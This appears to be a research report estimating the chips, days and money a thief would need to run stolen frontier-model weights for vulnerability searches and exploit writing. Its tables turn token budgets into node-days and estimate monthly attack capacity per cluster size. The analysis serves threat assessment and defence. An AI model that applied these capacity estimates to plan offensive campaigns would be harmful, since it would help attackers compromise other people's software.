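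Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 problems that Astra hadn't solved in Epoch AI's attempts were therefore solvable. Epoch AI doesn't give the cost of the outside solutions, so they could have come from a better model, a much larger budget or both.

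### The price of a single target

Supporters of the heavy-inference argument can point to the hardest tasks in each of these tests. The last few of AISI's security tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and the newest models make good use of budgets above 100 million. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. An operator with a small budget would not get these results and might not know that the model could achieve them.

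In dollars, though, these budgets are small for anyone with only one target. A billion tokens cost about $1,200 at $1.20 per million. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* shows that a low success rate, reported alone, can make a model look almost safe even when each success costs little. On one challenge, which involved misused encryption, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of its runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On another, which combined a known flaw with movement through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

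Irregular's second challenge might be cheaper still, because a successful run cost $7.15. If successes always come that early, an operator who stops every run at $10 would pay at most $240 per success. This estimate is fragile because the 4.16% success rate could reflect a single success in 24 runs.

The two readings differ mainly in whether they assume the model has a small but real chance of success at the task. If it does, an operator who can check answers automatically can keep running attempts until one succeeds, often for hundreds or thousands of dollars. If it doesn't, more attempts only add to the cost. The operator usually can't tell beforehand which is true, and a few failures don't settle it. Epoch AI made about three attempts at each of the 56 problems in the last row of its results, and a model with a one-in-three chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of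 the time.

It takes 29 straight failures to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success is below 10% per attempt. A failed attempt in the official run typically cost about $560, so 29 of them would cost about $16,000 for one problem. A determined operator could afford this for a single target, but testing all 68 problems to the same standard would cost up to $1.1 million.

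## From token counts to chips and days

Most of the costs so far are in dollars, but someone running a stolen model pays for chips instead of buying tokens. The node-day, which is one server with eight AI chips running for one day, is a convenient unit for the compute a job needs.

### What fits in memory

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the chips' own memory. The companies that sell closed models don't disclose their size, so this estimate uses an open model, Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, like its successor K2.6. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up about 1,000 GB. A node with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. The weights therefore fit on one node and leave about 128 GB free.

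Kimi's developer releases the weights at 4 bits, which halves their size. *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the running model's memory use at roughly 500 GB. That leaves about 628 GB free on the same node.

The spare memory has to hold the KV cache, the stored results from everything each agent has read so far. The space each token takes depends on the model's design. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of chips on real agent traffic, found that a node of B200 chips held about 22 million tokens of context for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a node of B300 chips held 43 million. The B300 node has about 720 GB more memory, so each extra token took up about 34 kilobytes. Kimi K2.5 lacks some of the compression in that newer model, so the estimates below assume 70 kilobytes per token.

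SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* reports that the traffic in that test comes from 393 recorded coding sessions, with a median request of 142,016 input tokens. At 70 kilobytes per token, a request of that length takes up about 10 GB. The 128 GB left over at 8 bits therefore holds about 12 agents, and the 628 GB left over at 4 bits holds about 60. The same 128 GB would hold about 600 chats of 3,000 tokens, the baseline length used earlier.

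These estimates assume that the eight chips divide the cache between them. vLLM (2026) points out that for models of this type, the most common way of splitting the work leaves a full copy of the cache on every chip. Eight chips then hold only as many conversations as one chip would, which cuts the 60 agents to eight and the 12 agents to one. Better software avoids the duplication but makes the chips exchange more data.

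Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark of real hardware, gives a similar order of magnitude. It replays coding sessions whose contexts grow beyond 100,000 tokens and counts how many agents a system can serve at once. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports first results of 1.4 agents per H200 chip and 57.5 per GB300, a much newer chip. At those rates, a node of eight H200s serves about 11 agents, while eight GB300s serve 460. The type of chip a thief owns may therefore matter more than the number of chips.

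When the memory is full, the server can move some of the stored results to its ordinary memory, or drop them and process the text again later. With 196 agents on the B200 node, Quilici and colleagues found that 73% of the input came from the chips' own cache and nearly 20% from ordinary memory. On H200s, the same method made agents wait unreasonably long as their number grew. Cached results also don't help if a request reaches a chip that doesn't hold them. This happened often in one setup for another model, MiniMax M3, where only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, when 96% could have.

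A stolen frontier model may also be much larger than Kimi K2.5. Quilici and colleagues put Claude Mythos in the same range as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, though Anthropic hasn't published a figure. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1,400 GB, which is more memory than an H200 node has. They don't fit on a B200 node either, once the server sets aside its working memory. At 8 bits, they would need three H200 nodes. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* reports tests of 35 setups, all on several nodes, and lists no result at 30 tokens per second per user or faster. One running copy of a frontier model therefore needs one to three H200 nodes, and at the low end it may serve only a dozen agents.

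### How much work a node does

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published unusually detailed figures for the service that ran its V3 and R1 models. The service used nodes of eight H800 chips, some for reading input and others for writing output. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports averages of 73,700 input tokens per second for each reading node and 14,800 output tokens per second for each writing node. The input figure includes cached tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) says that 56.3% of the input was cached, so each reading node processed about 32,200 new tokens per second.

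The time a job takes is then

**node-hours = new input ÷ input rate + output ÷ output rate**

with both rates in tokens per hour. DeepSeek's own day of traffic shows that this works. The service took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of them cached, and wrote 168 billion. At the rates above, the formula gives about 227 nodes for 24 hours. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports an average of 226.75 nodes. Such close agreement probably means that DeepSeek derived the rates from the same totals, so it doesn't confirm the speeds independently. It does confirm that adding the two terms is the right way to use them.

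Outsiders have matched these speeds. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the team behind the free serving program SGLang, reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. The test used 12 nodes of H100 chips and inputs of about 2,000 tokens, which are easier to serve than the longer inputs of an agent.

A thief with one node would process fewer tokens per second than DeepSeek does on each of its nodes. SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K2.5 on a single H200 node with 64 requests at once, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The node processed 1,174.5 tokens per second per chip, or about 8,350 input and 1,040 output tokens per second across all its chips. At DeepSeek's rates, one node would have done a second's worth of this work in a third of a second. The models and chips differ, but both models use a similar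 number of weights for each token (32 billion for Kimi and 37 billion for DeepSeek), so a threefold slowdown from working on a small scale is a reasonable estimate. At that speed, a node could process about 10,600 new input tokens per second or generate about 4,900 output tokens per second, if it did only one or the other.

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why a small operator loses so much with a model of this kind. Each token uses only a small part of the weights, and different tokens use different parts, so the chips need far more simultaneous requests before they can share each fetch of weights among many tokens. Large operators have enough requests, and they spread the model over many nodes to make room for them.

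### An allowance for cached input

The formula leaves out cached input, which makes up nearly all of what an agent reads. A typical turn in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* has 234,900 cached tokens, 1,600 new ones and 390 tokens of output. At DeepSeek's rates, the new input and the output take 0.08 seconds of one node's time. If a cached token takes a tenth as much work as a new one, as OpenAI's prices suggest, the cached input adds 0.73 seconds. If it takes a fortieth as much, as Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest, the cached input adds 0.18 seconds. In both cases, most of the estimate depends on this ratio, which no developer has published.

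Measurements on agent traffic make a tenth look reasonable. On GB300 chips, vLLM processed 83,000 tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 11,800 with Kimi K3, including cached tokens. At those speeds, eight chips would process the turn in 0.36 seconds with DeepSeek and 2.5 seconds with Kimi, and the formula's estimate of 0.8 seconds falls between the two. Kimi K3 ran at about a seventh of the speed despite having less than twice as many weights, so a larger model can slow the work down by more than its size suggests.

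The full formula is therefore

**node-hours = (new input + cached input ÷ 10) ÷ input rate + output ÷ output rate**

The 200-turn agent described earlier would use 2.5 minutes of one node's time at DeepSeek's rates, or 7.5 minutes at the rates for a single node. A thousand runs would take about two to five node-days.

### From dollars to tokens

The number of tokens that $20,000 bought in Anthropic's OpenBSD search depends on the mix of input and output. At the prices that Fort assumed for Mythos Preview, a million tokens cost $25 as new input and $125 as output. Cached input at a tenth of the price for new input would cost $2.50. The possible totals for $20,000 are:

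| If all the money went on | Tokens | At DeepSeek's rates | On a single H200 node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 160 million | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| New input | 800 million | 7 hours | 21 hours |
| Cached input | 8 billion | 7 hours | 21 hours |
| Cached input, but the thief's cache fails | 8 billion | 2.9 days | 8.7 days |

The number of tokens varies 50-fold, but the time on the chips varies only about twofold as long as the cache works. Prices rise with the work each kind of token requires, so not knowing the mix of tokens matters less than it seems to. Losing the cache matters more. In the last row, the thief's node has no room for the agents' histories, so it must process every token again. This is a real risk on a node with space for only a dozen agents.

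These estimates assume a model of up to a trillion weights. For a larger model, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports 3,976 tokens per second per chip on agent traffic, including cached tokens. At that rate, eight B200s would process eight billion tokens in 2.9 days. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* lists 344 to 370 tokens per second per H200, less than a third of Kimi K2.5's rate at a similar speed per user. If the two tests are comparable, running a model with 1.6 trillion weights on H200s would raise the estimate from 8.7 days to about 28.

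### Why price is an imperfect guide

DeepSeek's accounts put chip rental at $2 an hour, or $16 an hour for a node. At that rate, the 8.7 node-days in the worst row of the table would cost about $3,300, a sixth of what Anthropic says the search cost. A larger model could explain part of the difference. The rest is the seller's margin, which has to cover training, staff and idle chips.

vLLM offers a rough measure of that margin. It served Kimi K3 on 16 GB300 chips for $36.96 an hour and calculated that the same tokens would have cost $538 at the prices of Claude Opus 5, or 14.6 times as much. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ratio was 106. vLLM's makers want their software to look cheap, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how large Opus 5 is, so neither ratio is Anthropic's actual margin. They do make it likely that a dollar spent on tokens pays for much less than a dollar's worth of chip time.

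A thief's inefficiency works in the other direction. Serving on a small scale is about three times less efficient. Older chips can bring another factor of almost three, since SemiAnalysis found Kimi K2.5 up to 2.95 times cheaper per token on B200s than on H200s. The two factors multiply to about nine, which is less than the smaller of vLLM's ratios. If Kimi K3 is a fair stand-in, an estimate that ignores both the margin and the inefficiency should still be too high.

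That estimate doesn't depend on guesses about token counts or model size. At $2 per chip-hour, a node-day costs $384. If the full $20,000 price had gone on chips, it would have paid for 52 node-days.

### Four jobs in node-days

The same steps apply to four other jobs described earlier: the cheaper of Anthropic's two Linux exploits (under $1,000), the thousand runs on OpenBSD, ten of AISI's simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens each, and a sweep of the 7,000 entry points in Anthropic's broad test. Anthropic gives no cost for the sweep, so the table uses an assumed $20 per run, the average for OpenBSD.

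| Job | Low estimate | High estimate | If the whole price paid for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit, $1,000 | 0.006 node-days (9 minutes) | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Thousand-run search, $20,000 | 0.13 (3 hours) | 8.7 | 52 |
| Ten network attacks, 1 billion tokens | 0.04 (52 minutes) | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Sweep of 7,000 entry points, $140,000 | 0.9 | 61 | 365 |

For the three jobs priced in dollars, the low estimate assumes DeepSeek's rates and spending only on output. The high estimate assumes a single H200 node, spending only on cached input, and a cache that fails.

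For the network attacks, AISI fixed the number of tokens instead of the price. A billion tokens take the least chip time if they are all cached input and the most if they are all output. The last column uses the earlier estimate of $300 per run. If AISI's budget covered only new text, and its agents reread that text as often as the 200-turn agent does, the rereading would add about 11 days on a single H200 node, even with a working cache.

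The second table shows what a cluster could finish in 30 days if it did only one kind of job. Each range runs from the last column of the first table to that table's high estimate, because the low estimates are too optimistic for a thief, who is unlikely to have hundreds of well-run nodes.

| Nodes | Exploits at $1,000 | Thousand-run searches | Sets of ten network attacks | Sweeps of 7,000 entry points |
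|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 69 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 4 to 13 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 115 to 690 | 6 to 34 | 38 to 130 | 0.8 to 5 |
| 100 | 1,150 to 6,900 | 58 to 340 | 380 to 1,300 | 8 to 49 |

A thief with one node can attack several networks or write a dozen exploits in a month, if the model fits on that node. The thief may not be able to finish a search as large as the one on OpenBSD. With ten nodes, the thief can search several such programs, and a broad sweep takes between six days and five weeks. With a hundred nodes, or 800 chips, the thief could search dozens of major programs every month.

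A sweep is the only one of these jobs that would clearly take too long on a small cluster. But the sweep in Anthropic's test produced ten complete takeovers, at about six node-days each on the high estimate, or 36 if the whole price went to chips. A thief who needs only one takeover, in any program, could stop after the first.

### Work that can wait in a queue

A node-day measures total work, and the time until the job is done can be much longer or shorter. A thousand independent runs can wait in a queue. If each run takes the same time, the elapsed time is

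**elapsed time = (runs ÷ agents at once, rounded up) × time per run**

Suppose a run takes two hours and one node serves 12 agents at once. A single node then needs 84 rounds, or seven days, to finish the thousand runs. Ten nodes need nine rounds, or 18 hours. With 84 nodes, every run starts immediately and the search finishes in two hours. A hundred nodes would also take two hours, with 16 of them idle.

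A queue can also save work, because an operator with one node can stop as soon as a run succeeds. If exactly one file in the list has a flaw that the model will recognise, the operator will on average stop about halfway through.

The turns of a single run form a chain that can't be divided up like this. In 44% of the sessions SemiAnalysis recorded, the main agent started helpers that worked in parallel. This saved some time, but the main agent still had to wait for the helpers it depended on. The median group of helpers ran for 2.27 minutes.

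The speed of a chain depends on how fast one agent receives its tokens, so running extra copies would not make it finish sooner. Analytics Vidhya reports that DeepSeek's service averaged 20 to 22 output tokens per second. At that speed, the 200-turn agent needs about 80 minutes to write its 100,000 tokens, plus the time its tools take to compile and run programs.

This limit also narrows the estimate for the Linux exploit. If the whole $1,000 had gone on output, it would have paid for 8 million tokens. A single agent would have had to write 185 tokens per second to finish in half a day, about nine times DeepSeek's speed. Either several agents worked at once, or most of the money went on reading input. The second is more likely, given how other agents divide their tokens between reading and writing.

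### Buying speed for one agent

An operator can make one agent faster by serving fewer agents on the same chips. On the H200 node with Kimi K2.5, cutting the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to four raised the speed of each from 16.7 to 91 tokens per second but reduced the node's total output to a third. At the higher speed, the 200-turn agent's writing time would fall from 100 minutes to 18, at least with short contexts.

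The trade-off between each user's speed and throughput per chip gets worse at higher speeds. In one setup in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. TileRT, a program that takes this to an extreme, gives all eight chips of a B200 node to a single request. It reached 340 tokens per second with GLM-5.1, an open model, on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. At that speed, the 200-turn agent would write its 100,000 tokens in about five minutes, but its longer context would slow it down.

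A small cluster can therefore speed up one important run but not a thousand of them. Even then, the gain is limited because faster chips don't make the agent's tools finish sooner. If half of a 12-hour run is spent waiting for programs to compile and run, it would still take six hours even if the model generated text instantly.

### When delay matters

A thief who wants to read an enemy's messages within the next few years can let a node work through its queue for months. But delay is a serious disadvantage when someone else is fixing the same flaws.

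When a software maker releases a repair for a flaw, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users install the update. Carlini and colleagues call the repair "a roadmap to the bug" because it shows an attacker what was wrong. Writing an exploit from it takes one long chain of steps, which lasted half a day in Anthropic's example, so a thief with one node finishes about as soon as a thief with a hundred. More chips help only when there are many repairs to work through. If each of the 40 promising Linux flaws took half a day, a node that serves 12 agents would need two days, and four nodes would need half a day. That difference may not matter much, since many organisations take weeks to install updates.

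When searching for unknown flaws, the thief competes against defenders who search the same programs. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to the software makers and promises to publish the details no later than 135 days after each report. If the model fits on a single node, searching one program would take that node at most about 52 days, well within that time. The sweep of 7,000 entry points could take one node a year, and finishing it in 135 days would take three nodes.

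A slow thief loses more if the defenders find many of the same flaws. The overlap may be large if both sides use the same model. Anthropic gave each agent its own file to avoid this kind of overlap. A thief with few chips who starts with the most promising files of a famous program will probably find flaws the defenders have already found. The same thief might do better with obscure software that nobody else is checking, where a flaw can stay unfixed for as long as the search takes.

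## Whether the cost per task is falling or rising

The price of a fixed task has been falling fast, but the hardest tasks that models can do have become more expensive. Neither trend measures the cost for a thief with one set of stolen weights, who might hope to wait until the work gets cheaper, because the thief can't switch to a newer model.

### Why both trends can hold

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold per year from April 2024 to November 2025, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold per year. They calculated both trends from the same data, multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them.

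The two results are compatible because a new record takes far more inference than the old one. In the paper's example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. To see the pattern over several years, suppose the cost of any fixed task falls to a fifth each year, while each year's hardest task costs three times as much as the previous year's did when it was new.

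| Task | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest task of year 0 | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Hardest task of year 1 | not possible | $300 | $60 |
| Hardest task of year 2 | not possible | not possible | $900 |

Every row falls, but the price of the newest task rises from $100 to $900. The time it takes a new task to become as cheap as its predecessor was at first is

**years = ln(yearly rise at the frontier) ÷ ln(yearly fall for a fixed task)**

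which is about eight months here. With an 18-fold rise and a fivefold fall, it would be about 22 months.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a small benchmark of questions about analog circuits, shows costs both falling and rising. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for all 150 answers and about 95% costs $8, while the last 3.5 points cost another $20. Reaching a given score has become much cheaper, but a fully correct answer to any one question now tends to cost more than it used to, because answer length has grown faster than token prices have fallen.

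The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues are least certain for the work that most resembles a search for software flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, they estimate that the cost of a given score fell 4.7-fold per year. That estimate is based on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a rise of nearly half to a 32-fold fall. The estimated rise at the frontier is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

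### What an agent costs per hour of human work

Agents can cost more per task without becoming less efficient if the tasks are longer, since longer tasks take people more time too. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord therefore asked what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He wrote that over seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. The length of the tasks they could do had grown only a few thousandfold, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. Efficiency gains had offset some of the difference, but few people had checked how much.

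Ord's measure uses METR's time horizon, here at a success rate of 50%:

**hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of that horizon**

If an agent costs $10 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, it costs $5 per hour of human work, even if the agent finishes in ten minutes.

Ord first asked METR for its spending on each model. METR explained that it lets models run until their performance stops improving, and sometimes well past that point, so total spending isn't a good measure of how much a model needed. Ord then used a METR chart that plots the time horizon of several models against the money spent. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, he drew the line with this slope that just touches the model's curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the point of contact, which he calls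 the "sweet spot". Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and after it the gains shrink. Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, though he admits that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

He compared the results with the best rate for a human software engineer on the same chart, $120 an hour.

| Agent | Point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Share of the engineer's rate |
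|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its limit | $350 | 292% |

At the sweet spots, hourly costs vary 100-fold between models, while time horizons vary only about 15-fold. Models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour, though Ord calls this correlation weak. The increase is clearer within a single model. GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, or 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so each success costs twice as much as a single run if failed runs are as expensive as successful ones.

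Ord takes this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical uses of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. His caveats are substantial. METR only estimated the costs of the OpenAI models, using those of the older o1, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. Those models have the highest costs in the table, so much of the apparent rise depends on them. The chart covers few models, and some curves jump at the end because the model didn't give its answer until the last moment. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which he would need to do to show a trend over time. A later METR chart with more models shows the same correlation in tokens, with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

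The division may also exaggerate the cost. If the amounts on METR's chart are spending limits for each run, many runs will succeed before reaching them. On Irregular's network challenge, a successful run cost less than a fifth as much as the average run.

Ord divides cost by task length, which avoids what Redwood Research warns against, confusing larger tasks with higher spending relative to a person. Redwood expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the agent approaches its limit. It suspects that most progress in 2025 extended the range over which cost stays proportional, so that models did longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost. Its graphs illustrate this view with invented data, so they are not evidence for it. For tasks that are easy to check, Redwood also imagines a long range where doubling the time horizon takes eight times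 the compute. Ord's two figures for GPT-5 imply that each doubling multiplies the cost by almost ten.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly objects that Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it can't show what happens to the cost of a two-hour task once cheaper models can do it. Epoch AI accepts that a new ability may be expensive at first, but estimates that the cost then falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold per year. If the 10-fold rate held, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

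Several trends lower the cost of a given task. Better training lets small models match older, larger ones, and distillation speeds this up because developers can train a small model on a frontier model's written reasoning. Serving software gets faster and chips get cheaper. Models also learn to solve the same problem with fewer tokens. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year.

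Epoch AI expects that the fall in cost could slow. Models below some size may not work well as agents, however developers train them. Distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on real work, so they may save less in practice than benchmarks suggest. This brittleness could plausibly appear when an agent must find an unfamiliar flaw in a large program.

The dispute also concerns how much ability ends up in the weights. Ord argued that reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, mainly teaches them to use longer outputs, so each use requires more compute to get the benefit of the training. He estimated that developers need 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that he had to read the slopes from a few points on an OpenAI chart without numbers on its compute axis, and that training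 methods have probably improved since. If Epoch AI is right, newer weights contain more of the ability, and whoever steals them needs less compute to use it.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a larger estimate, a 13-fold fall in cost per year. The report, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. According to the Portuguese technology site Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the calculation includes the number of tokens each model uses. The same level of performance on a science test cost $0.30 per question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

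The test in that example is multiple choice, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes, so it is a poor stand-in for hours of work by an agent. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price falls 66% per quarter when a level of performance is new and 32% per quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and less than fivefold per year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. A thief never pays that extra charge, so saves nothing when it disappears. Thieves would presumably want the newest models, whose prices are the least reliable guide to the cost of running them.

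### The price of a finished task

A user who doesn't always switch to the cheapest model may see much smaller savings. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 published prices, adjusted for each model's capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, though it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, while the prices of models already on sale hardly moved.

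For a completed task, the result depends on the period:

| Months covered | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The three estimates also use different statistical methods, so the choice of months may not explain all of the disagreement. Every interval includes both a fall and a rise. The first version of the paper, from August, included a result for completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew it in the November version because the data don't establish it. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months, so they can't show whether a model came to use more or fewer tokens over time.

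Even the fastest fall within these intervals, about fourfold per year, is slower than Epoch AI or Gundlach and colleagues estimate. But Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market, while the other two estimates track the lowest price of reaching a given score. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's report, and Zhu says the data can't be used to test the report's result. The price of reaching a given score on well-known benchmarks has clearly fallen, but there is much weaker evidence that an ordinary buyer now pays less for each finished task.

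### Which savings reach a thief

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of the fall in price by looking at open models on their own. Many companies can host these, so competition should keep sellers' margins low. On a science benchmark, the cost of reaching a given score with open models fell 4.6-fold per year. Cheaper chips account for about 1.4-fold, and the paper attributes the remaining 3.2-fold to algorithmic progress, which includes better training data, distillation and new model designs as well as faster serving. Only faster serving lowers the cost of running a model whose weights stay the same, and the paper doesn't estimate its share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the same 3.2-fold estimate, gives a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

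*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines yearly gains of about 1.5-fold from chips and 3-fold from algorithms into at least a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of a task. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. With the chip gains alone, it would still cost about $88 million. A thief must buy or rent new chips to get even that saving, and export controls or a lack of money may prevent this.

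Better serving software can bring a large saving without new hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which it attributed to greater efficiency. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family, had rewritten parts of the serving process so that chips spent less time idle. If efficiency explains the whole cut, Luna became five times cheaper to run, but a price cut can also come out of the company's margin. Latent Space quotes OpenAI as promising "no change in intelligence" but also as crediting changes to the model itself, so some of the saving may depend on changing the weights.

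OpenAI's improvements are private, so a thief would have to wait for similar ones to appear in free software or use the stolen model to find them. Using the model this way is conjecture, but Sol's work on its own serving software suggests that a capable model could find some of them.

Scaffolds are easier to replace because they are separate from the weights and many are free. In Lu and Chen's study of known flaws, the choice of scaffold changed the cost per solved task more than elevenfold with the same model. Several years of cheaper chips would save less than that, but a thief who already uses a good scaffold can't make the same gain again.

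| Source of savings | Does a thief with fixed weights benefit? |
|---|---|
| Newer chips | Yes, if the thief can get them |
| Faster serving software | Yes, once it is public or the thief writes it |
| Better scaffold | Yes |
| Training the model to reason more briefly | Only with further training |
| Smaller model with the same ability | Only by training one or stealing again |
| Lower margins at AI companies | No |

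A thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. A single H200 node, at the 4,900 output tokens per second estimated earlier, would take about 2.4 days to write a billion tokens of examples, before any training. Whether a billion would be enough depends on the task, and the smaller model might lose the ability to find subtle flaws, which was the reason to steal a frontier model. Distilling would hardly be worthwhile for one search, which takes at most 8.7 node-days on the high estimate for a single node. It makes more sense for a state that plans to run the model for months.

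Fixed weights therefore lose their advantage even as they get cheaper to run. Suppose a job costs $100 at the time of the theft. A year later, new chips might cut that to about $70, while a buyer of the newest models might pay $10 to $20 for the same result. Open models trail the best ones by a few months to a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, so the stolen weights are most valuable before the thief can download an equally good model that is cheaper to run, which may be soon.

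### Whether the targets get harder

All of these estimates assume that the task stays the same, as a benchmark question does. But a program changes when its developers repair it. Defenders can search for flaws with the same models as attackers, and each flaw they fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find. Any estimate of how much this will raise the cost of finding the next flaw is conjecture, but results from 2026 suggest what the increase depends on.

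If developers add new flaws at a steady rate, the number present at any time is

**flaws present = new flaws per year × average years until someone fixes them**

A program that gains ten serious flaws a year, each lasting five years, contains 50 of them. If defenders use agents to cut the average life to one year, it contains ten. The chance that a random run finds a flaw might then fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and a 95% chance of finding one would take 15,000 runs instead of 3,000. On the high estimate for a single H200 node, the work rises from 26 node-days to 130. The increase could be larger, because defenders who use the same model will tend to remove the flaws it finds most easily.

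Firefox's developers have already removed large numbers of flaws with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. But one search doesn't find every flaw. Fort reports further vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview searched it. Repairs can also lag far behind discovery, as they did for nearly all the flaws Anthropic had found by April 2026.

Targets can also become harder to exploit even if their flaws remain. In *ExploitGym*, the standard defences made each success roughly six times as expensive for GPT-5.5. Those defences already exist, so the result measures the effect of using them, not a trend over time. But it shows that protecting a program can add more to an attacker's costs than a year of falling chip prices takes away.

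A thief's cost per flaw depends on whether runs get cheaper faster than flaws get rarer. If chips make each run 1.4 times cheaper in a year while the flaws the model can find become twice as rare, the cost per flaw rises by about 40%. An attacker who can keep switching to better models, and whose cost per run falls fivefold, would still pay 60% less per flaw.

Each repair also reveals a flaw that attackers can still use on machines without the update. If defenders find and fix more flaws, unknown ones could become more expensive to find, but attackers would have more known ones to use against anyone slow to update.
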